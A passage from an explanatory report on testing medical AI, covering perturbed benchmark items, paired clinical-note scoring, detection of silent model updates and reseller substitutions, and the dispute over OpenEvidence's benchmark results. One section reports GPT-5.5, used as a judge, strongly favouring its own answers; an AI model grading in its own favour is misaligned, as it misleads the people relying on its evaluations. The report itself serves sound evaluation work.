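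The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't measure current models. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest correct answers, which is one reason not to assume that current models would do as badly as Llama 3.3.

### Removing the image

Some medical benchmarks pair each question with an image, such as an X-ray or a skin photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need the images. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, removing the images lowered its score from 80.9% to 67.6%. The *JAMA* set therefore mostly tests reading, although it appears to test image interpretation. A hospital that wants a model to assess skin photographs can check any benchmark for this problem by running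 it with and without the images.

The team then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The table shows how GPT-5 did when the researchers also altered the options.

| Version of the options | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
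| In a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-5 answered 37.7% of the questions correctly without the image that it supposedly needed. When the wrong options came from unrelated questions (last row), its accuracy without the image fell to the level of guessing, so the original options must have helped it identify the answer. The model may have seen the questions in training, or the question writers may have written wrong options that make the right one stand out. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. With the image, the irrelevant options raised accuracy to 90.9%, which shows how much a multiple-choice score depends on the quality of the wrong options.

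The effect of reordering the answers is less convincing. Without the image, the model's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which Gu and colleagues interpret as reliance on the position of the answers. But this is a net loss of ten questions, and the same reordering gained eight when the model could see the image, so chance could explain both changes.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. By accuracy alone it was the worst model, but a hospital would want a model to refuse to diagnose an X-ray that has failed to load.

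In a final test on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They acknowledge that harder images may explain some of the drop.

### Clinical notes that differ by one sentence

Hospitals could use a model to check clinical notes for errors. Benchmarks for this task usually take a correct note and alter one sentence, for example by naming the wrong bacterium, so each erroneous note is paired with the correct original. The usual scoring treats each note separately. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) instead counted how often a model got both notes in a pair right. They tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of notes in English,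 Chinese and Japanese. The models saw one note at a time and had to say whether it contained an error.

A model that guessed at random on each note would get both right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average. The best, Qwen 3 32B, scored 28.0%, and the worst, Gemma 3 4B, scored 4.6%.

Many of these models nevertheless had respectable F1 scores. For error detection,

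F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of flagged notes that really contain an error and *R* is the share of erroneous notes that the model flags. If half the notes contain an error, a model that flags every note has a *P* of 0.5 and an *R* of 1. Its F1 is 0.67, though it never gets a pair right. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest scores for pairs.

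Gemma 3 4B was close to this extreme. It flagged 94.2% of the erroneous notes but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones. At those rates, if a hospital had 1,000 notes and 50 contained an error, the model would catch 47 errors and raise 882 false alarms.

"Below chance" sounds worse than it is for some of the other models. MedGemma 27B got both notes right in 23.1% of pairs, but it flagged 61.2% of erroneous notes and cleared 56.0% of correct ones, which is better than a coin would do. The explanation is that the two notes are almost identical, so the model usually gives both the same verdict. One can estimate how often it got both wrong:

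both right − both wrong = share of errors flagged + share of correct notes cleared − 1

This gives 61.2 + 56.0 − 100, or 17.2 points, so MedGemma got both notes wrong in only about 6% of pairs. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about four times out of five. For Gemma 3 4B, the same calculation gives 4.6% both right and 3.2% both wrong, which is hardly better than guessing. A hospital should therefore look at both figures.

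Zhang and Beheshti also asked the models to quote their evidence. On the largest English set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair, it had quoted the erroneous sentence in about 70% of cases, compared with about 13% expected from picking a sentence at random. The models seem to find the right sentence and then misjudge it, though the sentence that names the diagnosis is also an obvious one to quote.

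Prompts made a large difference here too. Across two prompts and two sampling settings, Llama 3.1 70B's score for pairs on one English set ranged from 9.0% to 45.2%. Language also appeared to matter, as Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the notes in the Chinese set and 69% in the Japanese set. Some of that difference is expected, because 64% of the Japanese notes contain errors, compared with half of the Chinese notes.

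These are mostly small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The only proprietary model in the study, GPT-5 mini from 2025, got 42.3% of pairs right on the largest English set, where the best open-weight model got 24.3%. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. They also cover only errors in which one statement replaces another. Testing for omissions, the most consistent weakness in summaries across the clinical suites, would require pairs in which one note lacks a finding.

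### Whether altered items are too artificial

A sceptic can say that altered items measure how models handle strange questions rather than how they would perform on a ward, since "none of the other answers" is never a patient's diagnosis.

This is a good objection to treating the scores as error rates. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues write that a system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 42% when a pattern is disrupted would be unreliable in clinical settings. Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, since a doctor who asks a model for advice doesn't usually supply four wrong answers. But the objection is weaker for alterations that resemble real events, such as images failing to load, patients confusing brand and generic names, or doctors writing down the wrong bacterium.

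A more difficult problem is that altering a question may make it harder for anyone. Testing doctors on both versions would show whether it does, but Bedi, Jiang and colleagues didn't test any. If doctors also lost 20 answers out of 68, the drop would reveal little about how models reason. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* did compare physicians with models, using new questions in which the familiar solution is wrong. The physicians did much better than o1 and other leading models of the time. Physicians can evidently handle unfamiliar questions that models get wrong, but this doesn't show how well they would do on the altered MedQA questions.

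Altered items are most useful for choosing between explanations of a model's failure. If a hospital's model misses errors in notes, testing it on paired notes can show whether it favours one verdict or cannot tell the notes in each pair apart. Clinicians still have to find out how often the problem occurs in the hospital's own notes.

### Running the same test twice

The best-known study of changes over time, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

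Like the models that flagged every note, the June version of GPT-4 settled on one answer, calling almost every number "not prime". The test had 500 primes and 500 other numbers, so the fall in GPT-4's score isn't clear evidence of a collapse in mathematical ability. The June version had also stopped working through the problem, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to four. Such large changes were not typical. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT through monthly and daily runs of existing benchmarks, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou note that most of the shifts it found were below 5%.

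On US medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of the changes were corrections, so a hospital that compares only the two totals would underestimate the number of new mistakes.

The paired test uses it. Suppose a hospital runs the same 500 items before and after an update. The model got 450 right before and 435 after. Of the 500 items, 30 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The other 455 show no difference between the versions, so the test ignores them. If the update had no effect, each of the 45 changed items would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √45, or about 6.7, so

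*z* = (30 − 15)/√(30 + 15) = 15/√45 ≈ 2.2

Chance alone produces a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in 20, so the hospital has reasonable evidence of a decline. An exact calculation is better for counts this small and gives a probability of about 4%. This is McNemar's test, which Bedi, Jiang and colleagues used to compare their original and altered questions.

If the hospital had treated the two runs as separate samples, it would have compared 90% with 87% and got a *z* of about 1.5, which is not convincing. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes differences in difficulty between items, but its result also depends on how many items changed. If 115 items had become wrong and 100 had become right, the net loss would still be 15, but *z* would be only 1.0.

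By the same formula, a drop as large as GPT-4's on the medical exam would reach 1.96 with about 270 questions, even if every changed answer switched between right and wrong.

A model can also change its answers when nothing has been updated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers between runs and the June version changed 7.0%, while 27% of answers differed between the two versions. Random changes go in both directions, so they don't create a false decline, but they make a real one harder to see. A hospital should run its test twice on the same day to learn how much the answers vary.

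A repeat test should also cover the whole set. If it includes only the items that the model got right the first time, the score can only stay the same or fall. False alarms add up over monthly runs, as they do across subscores. If each run has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is up to about 46%.

### Detecting a silent change

Because vendors can update a model without telling the hospital, it helps to have a cheap way of finding out when to rerun a benchmark. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the text itself instead of the scores. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, several times each, and calculates

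*D* = average similarity within the trusted outputs + average similarity within the service's outputs − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

The version that worked best measures the similarity of two outputs by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If both groups come from the same model, outputs are as similar between the groups as within them, so *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* could become by chance, the tester can shuffle the outputs between the groups many times and recalculate *D* each time. The trusted outputs can also be earlier outputs from the same service.

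In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta released. Each test cost less than a dollar. These results are also dated, but the method requires no answer key and works on long outputs such as summaries.

Newer methods need much less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens. They compared three methods on small models that they had slightly altered, using AUROC to measure how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones.

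| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | Right and wrong answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Wording of the outputs | 0.67 | $146 |

The small benchmark detected changes almost as well as the best method, and the margins of error overlap. Its cost is a serious problem for researchers who monitor hundreds of services. One project ran a broader benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A hospital with one model could easily afford $332, though a model that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

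Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI services. Two of the companies they contacted, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only a model's output, because only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, reveal these probabilities. They search for short inputs for which the model's first token varies between two options even at its least random setting. Suppose a model answers one such input with "The" half the time and "A" the other half. A tiny change in the weights can make it always answer "The". The team watched 53 services for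 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the company Together AI that it had begun to send requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. A hospital should therefore read its vendor's notices as well as run tests.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues ask models for a random choice, such as a number or a colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. With 250 requests, costing less than five cents in total, they could usually tell when a reseller had substituted one of 16 models for another. The 16 included recent models such as GPT-6 Luna. But changing the system prompt or the sampling settings could also make the test report a substitution when the model was the same, so a hospital that edits its own prompts should keep a fixed prompt for this test.

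An ordinary clinical benchmark will detect a large enough difference between services sold as the same model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on MedQA through Google's own service but about 37% through each of three unofficial resellers. The paper also checked the identity of the model behind 24 resold services, and 11 failed. A hospital that buys directly from the developer is less exposed to this risk.

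The cheap detectors can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. Log probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, which probably no clinician would notice. An alarm is therefore only a reason to rerun the benchmark.

### Changes that a fixed public test misses

A public test can also miss a change that matters greatly in one clinical area. Suppose that ten of a benchmark's 500 items concern drug doses for patients with kidney failure, and that an update makes the model get all ten wrong. By chance, another ten items become wrong and ten become right. With 20 items newly wrong and 10 newly right, *z* is 10/√30, or about 1.8, so the hospital sees no clear decline even though the update has made the model dangerous to use in its kidney ward. If the benchmark had no such items, it would not detect the failure at all.

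The benchmark's scoring can hide a change too. In the 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 a set of 50 programming problems and ran its output directly. The share of answers that worked fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, but the June version had mostly just added formatting marks around the code. Once the team removed them, 70% of its answers worked. A benchmark that cleans up the output before grading it would have shown an improvement from 52% to 70%, while software that used the raw output stopped working. A hospital program that copies a model's answers into a record could fail in the same way.

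Some faults affect only a fraction of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. At its peak, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, as the company explains in a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025). A rough calculation with invented error rates shows how an evaluation can miss such a fault. If 16% of 500 test requests hit the fault and one in ten of those answers becomes wrong, the model loses eight items. If chance also turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, *z* is 8/√28, or about 1.5.

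Other faults lie outside the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three changes in its products, including its programming tool, Claude Code. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark run through it would have missed them. According to the company's account of one fault, quoted in Willison (2026), the product was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. To catch a fault like that, a tester would have to open a session in the product, leave it for more than an hour and then resume it.

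## Independent benchmark tests of clinical products already in use

Testers can catch faults in a product as well as in its model by putting benchmark questions to the product itself. In June 2026, two research teams published tests of tools that doctors already use and reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, the best known of these tools.

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. It is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising. The company estimates that 40% of US physicians use it, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. UpToDate Expert AI is a paid product from Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the medical reference UpToDate. Both products use retrieval: they search a store of medical texts and base their answers on what they find.

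### Three tests at NYU Langone

The first team, at NYU Langone Health in New York, released a preprint in December 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). An extended version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, with newer models and a third test. The journal also published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026). The final study used three sets of questions:

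- 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA
- 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench, which three LLM judges graded by majority vote
- 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT during their work

For the third set, 12 physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system wrote them. Three physicians rated each answer. The team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with ordinary search results. The table combines the physicians' scores from the review file with the first two sets of scores, as reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

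| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence got 52 of the 500 questions wrong and Gemini got 13 wrong. The gap was smaller on the real queries, where all six systems averaged above 3. The physicians often scored the same answer differently, but usually by only one point. Their overall rankings were more consistent: all 12 placed the three general models above the two clinical products. Their flags for harmful content and invented facts did not differ significantly between the systems.

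The team could not say for certain why the products fell behind, because the designs are secret. The preprint suggests that retrieval can make an answer worse if the system finds the wrong text or uses it badly, and that the size and training of the leading general models may matter more than medical specialisation.

OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity (2.84), which the team took to mean that "its weakness was communication, not knowledge". The physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this. Physicians complained of disorganisation in 13 comments on OpenEvidence, but they mentioned incomplete content in 15 and the omission of something important for safety in 12, compared with four such omission comments for GPT-5.2. Comments were optional and the team categorised them afterwards, so the counts are rough.

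UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the three general models and OpenEvidence refused between 1% and 3%. The effect on UpToDate's average depends on how the physicians scored refusals. If they scored each refusal 1 on every criterion, UpToDate's average for the queries it did answer would be about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. In that case, its answers would be fine, and a hospital would need to find out which queries it refuses.

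### Objections and replies

Both companies objected. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology, citing "irredeemable methodological flaws". UpToDate's owner called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The journal's reviewers had already raised several of the same points.

One objection was contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and the general models may have trained on them. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm* (Palmer, 2026), OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, said his company had chosen not to. In reply to the reviewers, the team added the 100 real queries, which had never been public, and the general models still did better. Contamination may have widened the gap on MedQA, but the audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal described earlier suggests an effect of less than two points, and Gemini and OpenEvidence were almost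 eight points apart. OpenEvidence is also in a weak position to dismiss medical exams because, as the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering*, it had advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam the previous summer.

The reviewers' objection to HealthBench was stronger. OpenAI made the benchmark, an OpenAI model was the only grader in the preprint, and another OpenAI model came first. The team replaced the single grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This lowered OpenEvidence's score from 74.3% to 62.6% and UpToDate's from 75.2% to 61.3%, apparently for the same answers, and put OpenEvidence ahead. One reviewer was still unsatisfied because the models on the panel were also being tested, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as its main evidence.

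The reviewers also complained that the team had typed questions into the products' web pages but queried the general models through programming interfaces (APIs). A web page may add hidden instructions or cut an answer short. The team replied that neither product offered a public API. A reviewer then suggested matching the answers' length and format, but the team declined because doctors have to read the answers as the product gives them. This is a good reason if the aim is to compare products, but leaving the answers unmatched makes the cause of a low score harder to find.

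The test dates favoured the general models. The team collected the products' MedQA and HealthBench answers between September and November 2025, but ran the newer general models in February 2026. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the older models in the preprint also outscored the products. On HealthBench, the weakest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 87.7%, over 12 points more than either product. On MedQA, however, Sonnet led OpenEvidence by less than two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

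OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. His disclosures in the preprint include consulting work for Google. Blind grading limits how much such interests could affect the scores, but it does not prevent them from affecting the choice of the 100 queries. The team published only examples of the queries, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

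### A comparison that OpenEvidence won

According to Palmer, OpenEvidence asked other researchers to run a new comparison three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared. They released it as a preprint less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. The published set of questions, answers and ratings is called Real-POCQi. In one question, a doctor asked how soon after delivery to recheck HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, in a woman with prediabetes.

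For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers in identical formatting, without the names of the systems. The physician chose the better answer, or called a tie, on five criteria. In total, 149 physicians from 36 states made 1,156 comparisons. The main measure was the win difference:

100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that always wins scores 100, and one that wins as often as it loses scores 0. The table gives the results for physicians who saw the text without its citations.

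| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead measures how much more often physicians judged its answers more accurate, not how many more correct answers it gave. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and they saw no difference in the other 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician rated "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points but was still statistically significant.

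These physicians preferred OpenEvidence's sources by a wide margin even though they could not see the citations. They may have judged the sources by guidelines or trials named in the text of the answers, but some may have rated the answer they liked better higher on everything. The ratings on the five criteria are therefore not independent evidence.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part. The researchers have no affiliation with the company, and they fixed their statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. But only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians emailed completed the survey, and people who accept a company's invitation may be inclined to favour it. About half of the participants had OpenEvidence accounts. They favoured it on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among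 the others. Familiarity may therefore have increased the lead, but it cannot account for all of it.

### How the LLM judges differed from the specialists

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers. The three models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5, which the physicians ranked last on every criterion, strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

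The study measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Four systems form six pairs, so tau can be converted into the average number of pairs that a judge ordered as the physicians did, which would be three if the judge ranked at random.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
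| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

Combining the judges produced a worse ranking than using Gemini or Claude alone. Combining judges can cancel out their random errors, but one judge with a strong bias can still distort the result. The LLM judges also reported larger differences between the systems than the physicians did, so a hospital that relied on them could mistake a small difference for a serious gap.

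The physicians are an imperfect standard. Two who rated the same pair came within one point of each other on the five-point scale about 75% of the time, compared with 52% expected by chance. The judges also had no rubric, and Feng and colleagues had set them to reason as little as possible. These results are therefore weak evidence against the HealthBench panel at NYU, which had specific criteria to check.

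### Why the order reversed

The two tests with physicians differed in almost every respect.

| | NYU's real queries | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU's internal GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Physicians | 12, with no reported matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Rating | Each answer on its own | Two answers side by side |
| Criteria found in only one study | Safety, clarity | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
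| Access to OpenEvidence | Web page, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |

The source of the questions may explain part of the difference between the two teams' results, since doctors may ask different things of different tools, but it cannot explain all of it. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's questions were short and the ones from OpenEvidence far longer, although the 20 random examples that Feng and colleagues print are all a single sentence or less. Both teams also used questions from HealthBench, and their results still conflicted. On the 187 that Feng and colleagues tested, OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy and by 18.8 to 27.6 points on the other criteria. In NYU's test, which used a different sample, it trailed all three general models.

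New versions of the general models cannot explain the disagreement between the two studies either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other. Whether people or models did the grading doesn't matter much. At NYU, both the physicians and the LLM panel put OpenEvidence behind, while in the second study both the physicians and most LLM judgements put it ahead. Both teams also let the general models search the web and asked questions without follow-up, so these settings cannot explain the disagreement.

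Answer length had a clear effect, mainly on GPT-5.5, which gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference for completeness was −41.4 when its answer was shorter and +29.2 when it was longer. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its own answer was shorter, so length does not explain its win.

The remaining possible causes are the criteria, the choice of physicians, and the version of OpenEvidence and how the researchers accessed it. For HealthBench, the criteria are the most likely cause. As Bedi and colleagues objected, its rubrics favour the exhaustive, cautious replies that suit a chatbot for the public, whereas OpenEvidence is meant for doctors. A cardiologist asked which answer is more useful for clinical care could still prefer an OpenEvidence answer that loses many rubric points.

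Presentation is a plausible reason that the two studies differ on the real queries. The NYU physicians marked OpenEvidence down most for clarity, which Feng and colleagues did not score. Feng and colleagues also obtained OpenEvidence's answers through an API, to avoid formatting faults and cut-off text, and displayed all answers in the same layout. These choices could have removed much of the weakness that NYU found. If so, NYU's result is closer to what a doctor experienced on the web page in February, and Feng and colleagues' study is a better test of the content. This is a guess, because the product may also have improved between February and June.

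### Later comparisons

In a reply in *Nature Medicine*, Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati argue that NYU's limited benchmarks restrict the conclusions the study can support. Two other teams have produced new data.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, with 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 20 leading general and medical models and four clinical products, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The products' advice carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the other models and 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

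This result, from a test that OpenEvidence did not run, supports the second study's finding that retrieval products can beat general models. It doesn't apply to UpToDate, which was not included. A spokesperson told Palmer that Wolters Kluwer considers requests for API access carefully. Wolters Kluwer (2026) has its own validation framework, which combines automated tests with physician review, but a company's own checks cannot replace an outside comparison.

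Wu and colleagues also typed a subset of the benchmark's cases into products by hand. Whenever they had both scores, the manual score was lower than the API score. The manual tests came slightly earlier, so updates may explain part of the difference. An example prompt that encouraged complete answers helped the general models but made the clinical products worse. Using the same prompt for every system may therefore unfairly favor one type.

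The most recent comparison, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the type of question can matter. It tested ten systems in Chinese on three types of task. All ten scored at least 97.5% on guideline questions, so those questions could not distinguish between them. OpenEvidence came seventh on short scenarios that stated the clinical question, scoring 0.363 out of 1. On real laboratory reports, where systems had to identify the problem themselves, it scored 0.447 and came first, even after an adjustment for length.

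Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence's web page for both kinds of scenario, so the method of access cannot explain the change in rank between them. The results also show that OpenEvidence does not always rank behind general models when tested through its web page. But the benchmark relies mainly on Chinese guidelines and includes neither Claude nor Gemini, so it cannot settle the American dispute.

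### What the tests located

The win differences in Real-POCQi only compare the four systems with each other, so all four might be excellent or all might be unsafe. Such a ranking does not identify a capability gap that a hospital can fix. The study also has only about 21 questions per specialty, which is too few to show whether a product is weak in a specialty such as nephrology.

The studies did produce a few leads. NYU's results suggest checking which questions UpToDate refuses and whether doctors find OpenEvidence's answers hard to follow. The second study suggests that GPT-5.5 leaves things out because its answers are brief, which a hospital could test by asking it for more detail. The omission rates in Wu and colleagues' cases are the most useful finding, because specialists decided in advance which actions mattered and the rates do not depend on which other system each one was compared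 with.

An independent team could settle part of the dispute without collecting new answers, because Feng and colleagues released theirs. The team could recruit physicians without OpenEvidence's help and have them rate the released answers both one at a time on NYU's four criteria and in pairs on the original five. If OpenEvidence fell behind only under NYU's method, the rating method would be responsible. If it fell behind under both, the original choice of physicians would be the more likely cause.

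If OpenEvidence stayed ahead under both methods, the next step would be to run NYU's 100 queries and a sample from Real-POCQi on all the systems on the same day, testing OpenEvidence through both its web page and its API. NYU would have to share its queries, and OpenEvidence would have to grant access. Nadler told Palmer that the company would grant access case by case, and only if it could give researchers notes on their methods. Even then, researchers could not fully rule out that the product had improved between the two studies, because OpenEvidence does not number its versions and the one NYU tested in February may no longer exist.

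## Studies comparing benchmark scores with performance on clinical work and local records

Few hospitals can run their own comparison of products, so most will start from published benchmark scores. These scores are useful to a hospital only to the extent that they predict how a model will perform on its clinical work. A few studies have tried to measure this predictive validity, or have at least tested models on a single hospital's records.

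### A correlation of 0.59

The broadest comparison is Kim and Yoon's *Questioning Our Questions* (2025). They searched for papers from January 2023 to early January 2025 that tested at least three language models on clinical tasks, and extracted 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies. They also collected the models' scores on nine medical and six general benchmarks. For each clinical task, they compared how the models ranked on a benchmark with how they ranked on the task, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau.

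MedQA had the highest average correlation with clinical performance, 0.59. Kendall's tau was 0.52, so the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. The result varied widely by type of task.

| Type of clinical task | Tasks | Spearman's correlation with MedQA | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
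| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management of a patient | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

MedQA scores predicted performance on information extraction only slightly better than a coin toss would. This casts doubt on the preprint by Kellogg and colleagues, which lists medical knowledge benchmarks as a measure of accuracy for all eight capability families, including extraction.

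Two general benchmarks predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, and HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52. Clinical work doesn't require programming, so these correlations must come mostly from general ability. Much of MedQA's correlation probably has the same source. A hospital can use MedQA to predict that a leading model will outperform a very small one, but a low score is weak evidence of a specifically medical weakness.

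### What counted as clinical performance

Many of the clinical tasks in this comparison resemble exam questions. Multiple-choice questions produced 463 of the 702 results (66%), and 39% came from quizzes or board examinations. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 for tasks taken from board examinations and 0.54 for clinical vignettes, a category that includes fictional patients written by language models. The overall correlation of 0.59 therefore partly reflects how well one exam predicts another, and it probably overstates how well MedQA predicts performance on a ward. However, the answer format does not explain the whole correlation, which was still 0.55 for tasks that clinicians graded by hand.

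Kim and Yoon could not find 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores they needed, so they used a statistical program to estimate them from each model's other scores. When they hid some known scores to test the program, its estimates were off by two points on average. That is accurate enough to tell GPT-4 from a small Llama model but not to separate models with similar scores. They sometimes had to guess the model version too. If a journal article listed only "GPT-4", they assumed the study used the newest version available three months before the journal received the article.

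The average task compared 3.6 models. Three models can be ranked in only six ways. If their order on the clinical task were random, Spearman's correlation would be 1 for one of those rankings and 0.5 for two, so it would be 0.5 or more half the time. The overall figure averages over 94 tasks, which removes most of this noise, but the 0.80 for treatment comes from only five tasks and could easily be 0.5 in another sample.

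The models date from 2023 and 2024, and more than half of the results come from GPT models. MedQA may not rank the best models of 2026 as well as it ranked these, since they all score around 94%.

### Exam questions matched to real patients

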